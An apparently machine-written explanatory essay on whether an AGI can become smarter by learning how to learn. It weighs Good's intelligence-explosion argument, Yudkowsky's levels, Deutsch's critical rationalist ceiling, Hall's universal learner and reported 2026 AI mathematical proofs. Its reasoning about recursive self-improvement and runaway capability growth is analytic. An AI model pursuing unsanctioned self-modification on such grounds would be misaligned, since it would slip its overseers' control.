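# Can an AGI become smarter by learning how to become smarter? What self-improvement requires

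## What it means for a learner to improve itself

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself that leaves it better at its tasks. The idea matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Improving an AI is itself intellectual work, so an AGI could use its abilities to improve itself.

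An AGI might improve itself in two ways. The first is to learn how to think better, as people do. A student finds out how to take useful notes, or a chemist learns to run a controlled experiment, and each then learns other things more easily. The second is to alter the machinery that does its learning, which people can hardly do to their own brains. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the second way can achieve anything the first cannot. The 2017 post *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* presents the view of critical rationalists, who follow the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch. They hold that an AGI can become smarter only as people do, by acquiring knowledge, including knowledge about how to become smarter. Others expect a machine that can rewrite itself to become far better at learning than people are.

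### Three senses of "smarter"

A system may become smarter by coming to understand kinds of thing that were beyond it, by doing the same things faster or with fewer resources, or by knowing more. It can make one of these gains without the others. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a rise in speed alone does not count as a rise in intelligence. He illustrates this with an old argument in which chip designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and need two years of work to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and all the intervals add up to four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but even without them, no program would have come to understand anything new.

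The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, which improves when it gains members or organises them better. Adding members is much like adding speed, while better organisation looks more like a gain in knowledge.

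Researchers can easily measure one of these gains and report another. Several recent economic models of AI progress track computational efficiency, roughly the amount of research labour that a given stock of computers can supply. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that runaway growth in this quantity would be an efficiency explosion, and that the models leave out intelligence altogether. A program with one task improves when it makes fewer errors or gives the same answers using less time and memory. But Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a general system may gain in one area and lose in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is better.

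### Learning and self-modification

A learning procedure is the mechanism that turns experience into knowledge. In a person, it is the brain's circuitry. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and its learning procedure is the training algorithm that adjusts them. Ordinary learning adds knowledge without changing the procedure. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights or learning procedure.

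Suppose a program has to open a lock with a six-digit code. There are 1,000,000 possible codes, so at one try per second the search takes up to about eleven and a half days. If the program learns from the codes of the owner's other locks that this owner uses only odd digits, each digit has five options instead of ten. That leaves 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates, 64 times fewer, and the program can try them all in less than four and a half hours without any change to its source code.

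A processor 64 times as fast would have saved the same time on this lock. On a twelve-digit code, the faster processor would still cut the search time by a factor of 64, while the rule would cut it by a factor of 4,096. But a faster processor helps with every lock, and it can't cause the search to miss the right code, as a rule can. If the owner has used an even digit on this lock, the program will try all 15,625 candidates and fail, where the slow search would eventually have succeeded. A learner that relies on rules therefore also needs a way to detect when a rule has failed.

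The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "insight" for knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve. His example is calculus, which did this for a whole class of physics problems at once. The term comes from his 2008 dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). There he also contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched the raw tree of possible moves, with the champion Garry Kasparov, who searched among the regularities he had learned to see in the game.

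The odd-digit rule is useless if the owner prefers birthdays. A more general rule is to look for what the owner's codes elsewhere have in common before trying any codes. This rule is meta-knowledge, which is knowledge about how to find, test and use knowledge. The experimental method is a much broader example. A program that follows the general rule finds particular rules sooner than it did before, so it has become a better learner, again without any change to its code.

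In a computer, learning and self-modification are harder to separate than this suggests. The lock program could keep the odd-digit rule in a file of notes and consult it at every step, or it could rewrite its own search loop to run through 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both versions try the same codes in the same order, although the first is an example of learning and the second of self-modification. The general rule can also change from a piece of advice into a routine that runs before every search, at which point it is part of the learning procedure. In a neural network, training stores what the network learns in its weights, so learning a fact changes the network itself, even though the training algorithm stays fixed.

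Today's AI agents can also store changes in a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and stored notes around a language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts methods of self-improvement first by whether they alter the model or the scaffold. This distinction is useful, but where an agent stores a change does not determine whether it has become better at improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a more relevant test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. An agent that corrects a draft and then forgets the correction fails, as does one that adds to its memory under a rule that never changes. An agent passes if it revises the procedure it uses to propose or check its own changes. By this test, it does not seem to matter whether the lock program keeps its general rule in notes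 or in code, as long as it follows the rule.

Passing the test is close to what most writers mean by recursive self-improvement, which is self-improvement that also makes the system better at improving itself. Ord uses the term more broadly, applying it even where humans still do almost all the work. Under Yampolskiy's stricter definition, a system that buys more memory has not improved recursively, but one that invents a faster kind of memory may have. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met his standard, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) still found no deployed system that had convincingly met it.

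### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that such a process would outpace its makers comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also cited as 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

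Good skips a step here, since a machine that designs better than people may still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step. If people built the first such machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people could build. Because it designs better than people, it can build something more intelligent than that best machine, and so more intelligent than itself. Repeating the step gives a chain of machines, each built by the one before it.

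Good's argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers a case where the thesis fails, in which a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever but never exceed their starting intelligence by more than about 21 percent. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on how hard design becomes, which his premises do not establish.

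*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms that could in principle be measured. Suppose the efficiency of the AI's algorithms rises by 1 percent while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Progress accelerates by itself only if human and artificial researchers then add to that efficiency at a rate more than 1 percent higher than before. This increase includes both the direct effect of the better algorithms and the effect of the more capable AI systems they make possible. If the increase is smaller, growth slows toward zero. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged from admittedly rough data that this feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

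Another objection is that intelligence may not be a single measurable thing. Chalmers thinks the argument survives this, because it needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, whose growth brings proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. That capacity must also be linked to the abilities people care about. This link is a substantive assumption, since getting better at programming might also make a system better at mathematics but do much less for its wisdom.

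Good's argument does not require a machine to rewrite its own code, since it can build a separate successor. The premises also leave unspecified what makes one designer better than another. A designer could satisfy them by having better circuitry, or solely by knowing more about how to design. So even if the argument is sound, it leaves open which of the two ways of improving would make machines smarter.

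### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky addressed this in a December 2008 essay. He wrote that a long chain of earlier work lies behind any solved problem, and he divided that chain into five levels, admitting that the boundaries were partly arbitrary. The table compares a person building a bridge with a machine tasked with writing a chess program.

| Level | In the person | In the machine |
|---|---|---|
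| Object level | Building this bridge | Writing this chess program |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | How chess and game-tree search work |
| Meta-knowledge | Science and mathematics, as ways of finding things out | How to go about solving a programming problem |
| Cognitive | The neural circuitry that perceives, remembers and reasons | The algorithms that do the same work, such as the one that stores and retrieves memories |
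| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | The human programmers who wrote those algorithms |

Human self-improvement belongs in the middle of the table. People use what they know to learn more, and occasionally to find better ways of learning, but their brains' basic circuitry stays much the same. Yudkowsky thought that people underrate this circuitry because they can't observe it working. Someone looking at a tree knows what she sees but has no idea how her visual cortex lets her see it. He suggested that one has to look at a chimpanzee to find a mind with noticeably different circuitry.

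Now suppose the machine must instead write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, where X is the algorithm its own memory uses. At first this is one more object-level problem, which the machine attacks with the knowledge and methods it already has. But if it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and face its next problem with a better memory, whereas a neuroscientist who discovers how memory works still has the same hippocampus. The machine's object-level work has then taken over the job its programmers used to do. Closing the loop means that the output of the lowest level in the chain shapes the cognitive level.

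Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest might receive $10 a year, for a total of $30 after three years. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. The first investor's return is *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the yearly payment. The second investor's total grows in proportion to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky did not believe that equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI, or that self-improvement guarantees rapid growth. He expected such a system either to stall almost at once or to improve very quickly, with little chance of a steady pace in between, though Hanson disputed this forecast.

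Self-improvement can stall even in a closed loop, where a system improves the part of itself that makes the improvements. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting programs faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on itself. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes it perhaps 20 percent more efficient, the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The compiler applies its existing optimisations faster, but it has not gained any new ones.

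In human history, by contrast, improvement has continued for a very long time while the lower part of the table has stayed nearly fixed. The wiki of the LessWrong forum counts this progress as self-improvement but not as recursive, arguing that people today are born with the same brains as people fifty thousand years ago. It also predicts that, with brains unchanged, discovery must one day require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. But the experimental method made people better at improving what they know, which literally meets the usual definition of "recursive". The wiki's conclusion depends on assuming that changes to the brain count and changes to method do not. We still need to determine how far each kind of change can go, and we cannot do that by choosing a definition.

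### Four questions for any case of self-improvement

Evidence on this point comes from particular learners and programs, and it helps to ask the same questions about each. The first is whether the improvement was in the range of things the system can understand, its speed or cost, or its stock of knowledge, and at which of Yudkowsky's levels it occurred. The second is what knowledge the improvement required, and whether the system found that knowledge itself or its makers built it in from the start.

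It also matters who or what judged the result. The new memory algorithm has to be judged before the machine can install it. The new version may store more but retrieve it less reliably, or give better answers more slowly, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the machine uses its memory for. The compiler is simple to judge, since a clock and a check that the output is still correct are enough.

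The last question is where and why the improvement stopped. The compiler stopped improving because it had applied all the optimisations its programmers gave it, and a faster computer would not have helped it improve further.

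## The critical rationalist case that an AGI can only improve as people do

Good's argument depends on each generation of machines being more intelligent than the one before. Critical rationalists think intelligence in this sense has an upper limit, and that people have already reached it. On their view, an AGI might know far more than any person, but it could never understand something that people are incapable of understanding.

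### The argument in the 2017 post

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* makes the case in prose. Set out as numbered premises and conclusions, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Minds create knowledge only by guessing ideas and looking for errors in their guesses.
2. A mind can create either all the knowledge that it is possible to create or none at all.
3. People can create some knowledge, so they can create all of it.
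4. Therefore no AGI can have a greater capacity to create knowledge than people have.
5. The speed at which a mind creates knowledge depends mainly on the ideas it already has, and faster hardware does little to raise it.
6. Therefore an AGI, like a person, can become smarter only by learning, and above all by learning how to think better.

The first premise is Popper's view that observations can't produce a theory by themselves, because a learner needs a problem and some idea of an answer before it knows what to observe. The learner can then find errors in a guess by experiment or by argument, and these criticisms can themselves be criticized. In the discussion below the post, its author defines knowledge as information that solves a problem, and he accepts a piece of knowledge as long as he knows of no unrefuted criticism of it.

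The argument depends mainly on the premise that a mind can create either all possible knowledge or none. The author calls a mind that can create all of it a universal knowledge creator, and he compares it to a universal computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Washing machines contain general-purpose chips because it is easier to make a universal chip and program it than to design a limited one. He thinks the same is true of minds, because guessing and criticism work on any problem and an engineer would have to do extra work to confine them to a few. He infers that our ancestors became universal in a single jump, perhaps after a small change in the brain, and that AI will arrive in the same way. In his view, dogs and the Go program AlphaGo create no knowledge and only tune algorithms that evolution or programmers gave them.

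On speed, the author claims that people do not fully use their brains' computing power because some of their ideas block others. He blames static memes, Deutsch's term for ideas that spread from mind to mind and leave people biased or self-deceived. An AGI that grew up in human culture would pick these up too, which is partly why he ranks good philosophy first among the things it should learn.

When a commenter thought he was ruling out recursive self-improvement altogether, he replied that he had no objection to an AI becoming smarter by learning how to become smarter "and recursing on that". He denied only that this could give it more potential to create knowledge than people already have.

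But even if there is such a ceiling, learning may not be the only way to get closer to it. Suppose two minds could both eventually understand everything, and one alters its memory so that it forgets less. After ten years, that mind will understand more than the other, although its ceiling hasn't moved. To exclude such gains, the argument needs both the premise about speed and the post's claim that nobody can upload knowledge into a mind, because each mind has to recreate an idea through its own guesses and criticisms.

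Copying an AGI looks like an exception to that claim. Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, asked Deutsch what would happen if someone replicated a mind a billion times on computers. Deutsch accepted that exact copies were possible, but he expected no explosion in their numbers because somebody would have to pay for each one's memory and processing time. Still, each copy would have all the original's knowledge without having guessed or criticised any of it. An AGI that had spent years learning physics could produce a second physicist for the price of a computer, which no human physicist can do.

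### Deutsch's argument from hardware and software

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AGIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch took this to mean that AGIs and people are capable, in principle, of all the same types of cognition.

The first half concerns hardware. A human brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch even thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons to install it.

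The second half concerns software, and whether there are concepts we could never understand, however much hardware we add. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any part of the brain specialized for such a concept would still be a computer, so an artificial device could compute the signals it would send to the rest of the brain. A person who lacked that part could use the device instead.

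Universal hardware means that a brain could run any program, but a mind is one particular program. A commenter on the 2017 post objected that a mind might not be able to solve every problem that its hardware could. Deutsch himself told the psychologist Steven Pinker, in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that a bare universal machine mainly lacks knowledge. So the argument depends on the claim about software, that no explanation is out of reach for the program people already run.

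Patel asked whether Deutsch had a strong reason to reject the view that some interesting problems are insoluble in principle. Deutsch said no, because this was a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute. He argues that anyone who asserts a limit has to explain why it exists, as mathematicians do when they prove a proposition undecidable, and that the limits people have proposed for human understanding come with bad explanations. He is similarly modest in his conversation with Naval, saying that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI.

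One commenter on the post thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. If someone claims that people can jump any height, nobody else has to prove that they can't. This objection seems right for the argument about AGI. Not knowing of any limit is a good reason not to assume one, but the fourth step of the argument depends on the stronger claim that no limit exists.

The same commenter objected that Deutsch's supporters count too much as human ability. Deutsch says knowledge has "reach" when it can solve problems other than the one it was created to solve. A defender of the post asked why our knowledge should ever fail to reach a given part of reality. He argued that our ancestors on the savannah had the potential to build a nuclear reactor, even though they could not build one then. The commenter imagined an AI the size of a planet that can barely understand some extremely complex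 problem. If people count as able to understand that problem because their machines might one day build machines that build the AI, the commenter argued, then slime mould can understand a nuclear power station, because its distant descendants might design one.

A defender could answer that a person with added hardware is still the same person, while the slime mould's descendants are not the slime mould. That is plausible if the hardware only improves memory, but less so if it does nearly all the thinking. Adding hardware also changes a mind's machinery, so Deutsch's claim that people can match AGIs depends on the kind of improvement that the 2017 post plays down.

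### What universality leaves out

Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For thirty cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 140 trillion years, roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Since 1962 mathematicians have known a better method, which finds the shortest routes through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups. It takes roughly 30² × 2³⁰ steps, or about 10¹², so the same computer would finish in about 17 minutes. No realistic improvement in hardware could have produced that speedup, which is a point in favour of the critical rationalists.

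However, a person who carries out the better method by hand, at one step per second, needs about 31,700 years and somewhere to write down billions of intermediate results. The person and the computer are both universal and have the same method, but only the computer will get the answer. Universality determines what a machine can compute given enough time and memory, but not how much of either it needs.

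Deutsch would say that the person should use the computer. That is enough if they only want the route, but it may not be if they want to understand an explanation. If an explanation had 10¹² steps and no shorter form, a person could have a computer confirm it but could never follow it. Nobody knows whether any important explanation is like this.

The commenter who raised the jumping example also posed a challenge about speed, in which two people run the same chess program under tournament time limits, one on the hardware that DeepMind used for its chess program AlphaZero and the other on a 486, a processor from 1989. A defender referred him to one of Deutsch's books. A better reply might be that choosing a chess move creates no knowledge. But making and criticising guesses also takes time. If two minds are equally good at guessing, the one that can try a thousand guesses while the other tries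 one should find its errors sooner. The commenter also found it odd that humans would evolve a brain that needs so much energy if much of its capacity went unused.

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) calculated that if chips kept improving at their historical rate, the software of the first human-level AI would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later on hardware of the same cost. The AI could then take a college course, including all the homework, in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall does not think that speed changes what a mind can ultimately do, although he admits that it is hard not to think of such a mind as more powerful than ours.

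Deutsch has a better reason to doubt that hardware is the bottleneck. In his conversation with Pinker, he argued that an AGI trying to improve its own hardware would have to do science, which requires experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment run faster. Pinker had just made a similar point about clinical trials. The need for experiments limits how fast an AGI could improve in chemistry or medicine. It matters much less in mathematics and in parts of software engineering, where a computer can check many results almost as fast as it produces them.

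### Differences between people

If everyone can create all knowledge, the large differences in what people manage to learn are puzzling. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have devised the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch answered that they could learn it. He accepts that brain damage can leave someone unable to do such tasks, but he thinks a problem that affects nearly a quarter of a population must lie in software, by which he means ideas, habits and wants. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone from a culture that doesn't value logic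 would have to learn more than a language to understand quantum computing, but Deutsch sees no other barrier. Patel found it strange that so many people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. He thought it simpler to suppose they had less cognitive power.

Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of 0.8, about what he would expect if one person took the test on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies control for only a few of the possible causes. Parents might unknowingly respond to some trait in a child, and how they treat the child at about age four might determine the child's IQ. If identical twins share the trait, their scores will match even though no gene acts on their brains' ability to learn.

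Such a trait might exist, but Deutsch has to assume it works in much the same way across very different families and that every researcher has missed it. Pinker, speaking to Deutsch in Walker, listed other methods that point to genes, including comparisons of adopted with biological siblings and searches of the genome. He agreed with Deutsch that genes might act indirectly, for example through a person's looks, and that heritability measures differences within a group and can't explain how one person came up with a new idea.

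The twin studies therefore can't show that anyone has a ceiling, since a slow learner might learn the same things later. But they are evidence against the premise that how fast people learn depends almost entirely on their ideas. If inherited differences in brain circuitry make some people better learners, an AGI that could alter the corresponding part of itself might become a better learner too. It would need knowledge to find the right change, but the change would improve its machinery.

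### Can a mind create some knowledge but not all?

Patel's next example was a cat that has never seen another cat open a door. It climbs on to a counter, jumps on the door handle, and gets out, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that animals constantly deal with situations they have never met, as a wolf does when it chases a rabbit through an unfamiliar pattern of trees. The wolf's genes contain a sophisticated program that turns what it sees into suitable behaviour, and another wolf with that program would do the same in the same circumstances. A program for jumping on branches might also work on door handles. In his view, telling a story about a wolf takes much less programming, but no animal can do it.

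Commenters on the post raised similar cases. Two pods of orcas hunt seal pups by briefly stranding themselves on the beach, and adults appear to teach the technique to their young, while orcas elsewhere don't hunt this way. A defender of the critical rationalist view guessed that something in the orcas' gene pool was responsible, and added that video game characters also store data and read it back later. Another commenter complained that a defender could attribute any clever behaviour to the flexibility of an inherited program. That complaint is fair unless critical rationalists can say in advance what an inherited program could not do. Deutsch tries to do this with his storytelling example, but it separates animals from people without showing that animals create no knowledge.

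AlphaZero learned chess concepts that its makers can't have put into it, because no person had them. A defender in the thread was right that the makers knew learning by self-play suits chess and does not suit poetry, and that the program never had to discover this. But they did not know the strategies it would find. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) describes how the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim picked out several concepts in AlphaZero's play that were new to people. She first checked that a weaker network could learn them, then showed chess grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters became more accurate at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts.

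Adam and Eve, a pair of robot scientists, are another awkward case. A commenter described them as forming hypotheses about yeast, designing experiments that could refute as many as possible, and running the experiments in an automated laboratory. They rediscovered known parts of cell biology and later made new discoveries about several genes. These findings count as knowledge under the post author's definition, which is information that solves a problem. But no one expects the robots to play the piano or run a nail salon, and a defender of the post had said that anything able to generate ideas, test them and run experiments could in theory do both.

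Critical rationalists themselves accept an even clearer example, biological evolution. According to the post, evolution created the knowledge in a dog's genes. Deutsch told Naval that evolution has a limited range because it can only proceed by small changes that each leave the organism alive. It could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, since asteroids strike too rarely to exert any pressure on a species. Human explanations can cross such gaps. By this account, evolution can create some knowledge but not all of it, which contradicts the all-or-none premise unless the premise covers only explanations. The comparison with computers doesn't save the premise either. Deutsch recalled to Pinker that washing machines used to run on custom circuits that could do nothing else. Limited devices are therefore possible, and manufacturers replaced this one because universal chips became cheaper.

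Deutsch has a stronger argument for the weaker claim that any fixed limit on what a machine can think about will eventually stop its progress. He argues that no one can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. Suppose someone in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity and had confined it to the subjects that seemed relevant. Nobody would have included the properties of the uranium atom, so the machine could never have invented nuclear power. On this view, a limited machine can create knowledge, but only up to a point. That would explain why many self-improving programs stall, but it is also compatible with machines becoming more general by degrees.

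### Hall's universal learner

Hall approaches the same question through the history of AI. He defines a universal learner as a program that can improve itself without limit, and distinguishes this from human-level intelligence. People may be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine can improve without limit. When Hall wrote, researchers had tried for half a century to make programs that kept learning, and every program had eventually stopped. Many called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agrees that the evidence so far supported them, but asks whether all programs must have the same limitation.

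He sets out three arguments that it must. The first is that animals learn, but a chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and human learning slows down after childhood, with no sign of runaway improvement. The second is that AI programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The third, more theoretical argument is that any learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some conclusions to others that fit the same data. A stronger bias helps the learner find the answers its assumptions favour faster, but also makes it miss more answers. So any learner fast enough to be useful would have to be limited.

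On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every computable pattern that could have produced the data and favours the simpler ones. It will find any regularity in the data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent ever better approximations. Critical rationalists can't use this argument, since they deny that anyone learns by induction. The argument also doesn't settle whether the better approximations would take too much computation to be practical.

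Hall also notes that evolution searches and builds on what it finds, much as the failed programs did, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it didn't, he infers that some technique must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex. He sees another sign of universality in people. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than ours, yet their technology stayed much the same for about 100,000 years. Hall thinks so large a difference in results must come from a difference in kind, similar to the jump that the 2017 post describes.

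Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. One person has a limited memory, learns slowly, and dies. A person can get stuck with the wrong bias, as geologists did when they resisted Wegener's theory of continental drift. A community can try many biases at once and keep the one that fits. Scientists have repeatedly replaced their assumptions, including ones as natural as the idea that the ground is at rest. Hall sees no upper bound on what a scientific community can learn. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so a universal learner is possible.

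Hall reaches nearly the same conclusion as the critical rationalists, that machines will differ from us in quantity and not in quality, but he drops their third premise as it applies to individuals. He suspects that the average person is just below universality and that contributing to unlimited improvement takes the ability of a research scientist. If so, a small gain in a learner's ability could matter enormously, because speeding up an average mind a thousandfold might just get a lot of work done, while speeding up a brilliant one by the same amount might start a takeoff. This is speculation, and so is Hall's claim that science has no upper bound, which he infers from a few centuries of progress. His argument does imply that an AGI could change itself without rewriting its learning procedure, by adding members to its community and giving them different biases.

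### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The all-or-none premise faced a much harder test in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI published many more results on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts divided into 372 groups, alongside its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to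 a single prompt.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is infeasible to compute even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. The proof has passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information unlike those specialists already knew. Aaronson also lists a faster method of multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

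These results are knowledge by the definition in the 2017 post. Deutsch can't easily treat mathematics as a special case, because he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other kind. He also can't dismiss the proofs as mere recombinations of earlier ideas, because he argued in the same conversation that a skyscraper is not just a recombination of what people knew when they were banging rocks together, even if they got there in small steps.

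A critical rationalist could credit the programmers, as the post's author did with AlphaGo. But nobody at OpenAI knew the new code, and the pace of the model's progress surprised the company's mathematicians. The alternative is to accept that the model is a universal knowledge creator, and therefore a person, but its results alone don't establish that. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, whom Patel interviews in *Grant Sanderson*, had correctly predicted three years earlier that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be one more benchmark and not the arrival of AGI.

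It seems more likely that the model creates knowledge in some fields but not all, which would make the all-or-none premise false. The post's author had asked how anyone would limit guessing and criticism to a subset of problems. The limit may come from what criticism is available. For example, a program that guesses proofs and keeps those that Lean accepts has a reliable source of criticism in formal mathematics but none in poetry or politics, so its designers don't have to do anything extra to confine it.

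According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice considerate fără soluție*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers has said that AI systems rose within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher. This looks more like gradual improvement than a jump, but it isn't conclusive, because a child also improves gradually, and critical rationalists say that the child was universal from the start.

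The proofs also bear on whether people can understand whatever a machine can. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, almost nobody understood any of them, and Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI help. She still thought there might be a more natural proof, and that people had a lot to learn from this one. In November a researcher used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson had co-authored. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson accepts the proof without fully understanding it, but a group of leading researchers has explained the result. So far this fits Deutsch's view that people can catch up, though they have taken longer to understand some proofs than a machine took to find them.

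### Deutsch's reply to Altman

Deutsch has long distinguished AI from AGI. A summary of his talk in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* states that progress in one is not progress in the other. On 24 September 2025 (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked him what would change his mind. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, which problems it had considered, and why it chose that one. Deutsch agreed that this would be a test of AGI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…*.

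The article also objects that a model might solve quantum gravity and still lack mastery of many other subjects. This is a good objection unless the all-or-none premise is true. If a mind that can create some knowledge can create all of it, one sufficiently clear case is enough, and Deutsch can accept a test drawn from a single field. If the premise is false, passing the test would show only that the model is very good at physics.

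Deutsch says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He doesn't count turning a prompt into an output as this kind of thinking. He had defended this view to Pinker by arguing that anyone looking for a new source of electricity in 1900 had to decide whether to pursue steam, chemistry or sunlight, and that a mind that can't revise the values behind such decisions will eventually reach a dead end.

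His reply came a year before the mathematical results, which meet only part of the test. The model solved hard problems, and OpenAI published ten summaries of how it had approached some of them, but people had chosen the problems. The results also fall short of what Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asked for in June 2026. In Albergotti (2026), *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, he describes true creativity as forming a new concept that doesn't merely extrapolate from what people know, and proposes testing for it by seeing whether an AI with only the evidence Einstein had could rediscover relativity. A new code for an existing conjecture is original, but mathematicians had already framed the question it answers.

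Creating knowledge does not require choosing the problem, however. A doctoral student who proves a theorem that her supervisor suggested has still created knowledge. The model must also have chosen for itself which approaches to follow and which to abandon. Deutsch's criterion does matter for self-improvement, because a system that improves itself without help has to decide which of its own faults are worth working on. Working through a list of 4,000 problems from its makers gives it no practice at that.

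## What learning how to learn has done for people

Critical rationalists expect an AGI to become smarter as people do, by learning better ways to think. How much improvement to expect from this depends on how much such learning has helped people. Psychologists have measured its effects on individuals, and the history of science gives a rougher measure of its effects on humanity as a whole.

### A runner who could remember 82 digits

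In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) trained a long-distance runner, SF, to repeat strings of digits. An experimenter read out one digit per second. After a correct answer the next string was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. On the first day SF managed seven digits, which is average. By the fourth day he had reached eight or nine and said he could go no further. On the fifth he passed ten, and he kept improving for two years. After 264 sessions his best was 82 digits, compared with around 20 for the longest spans in the earlier literature.

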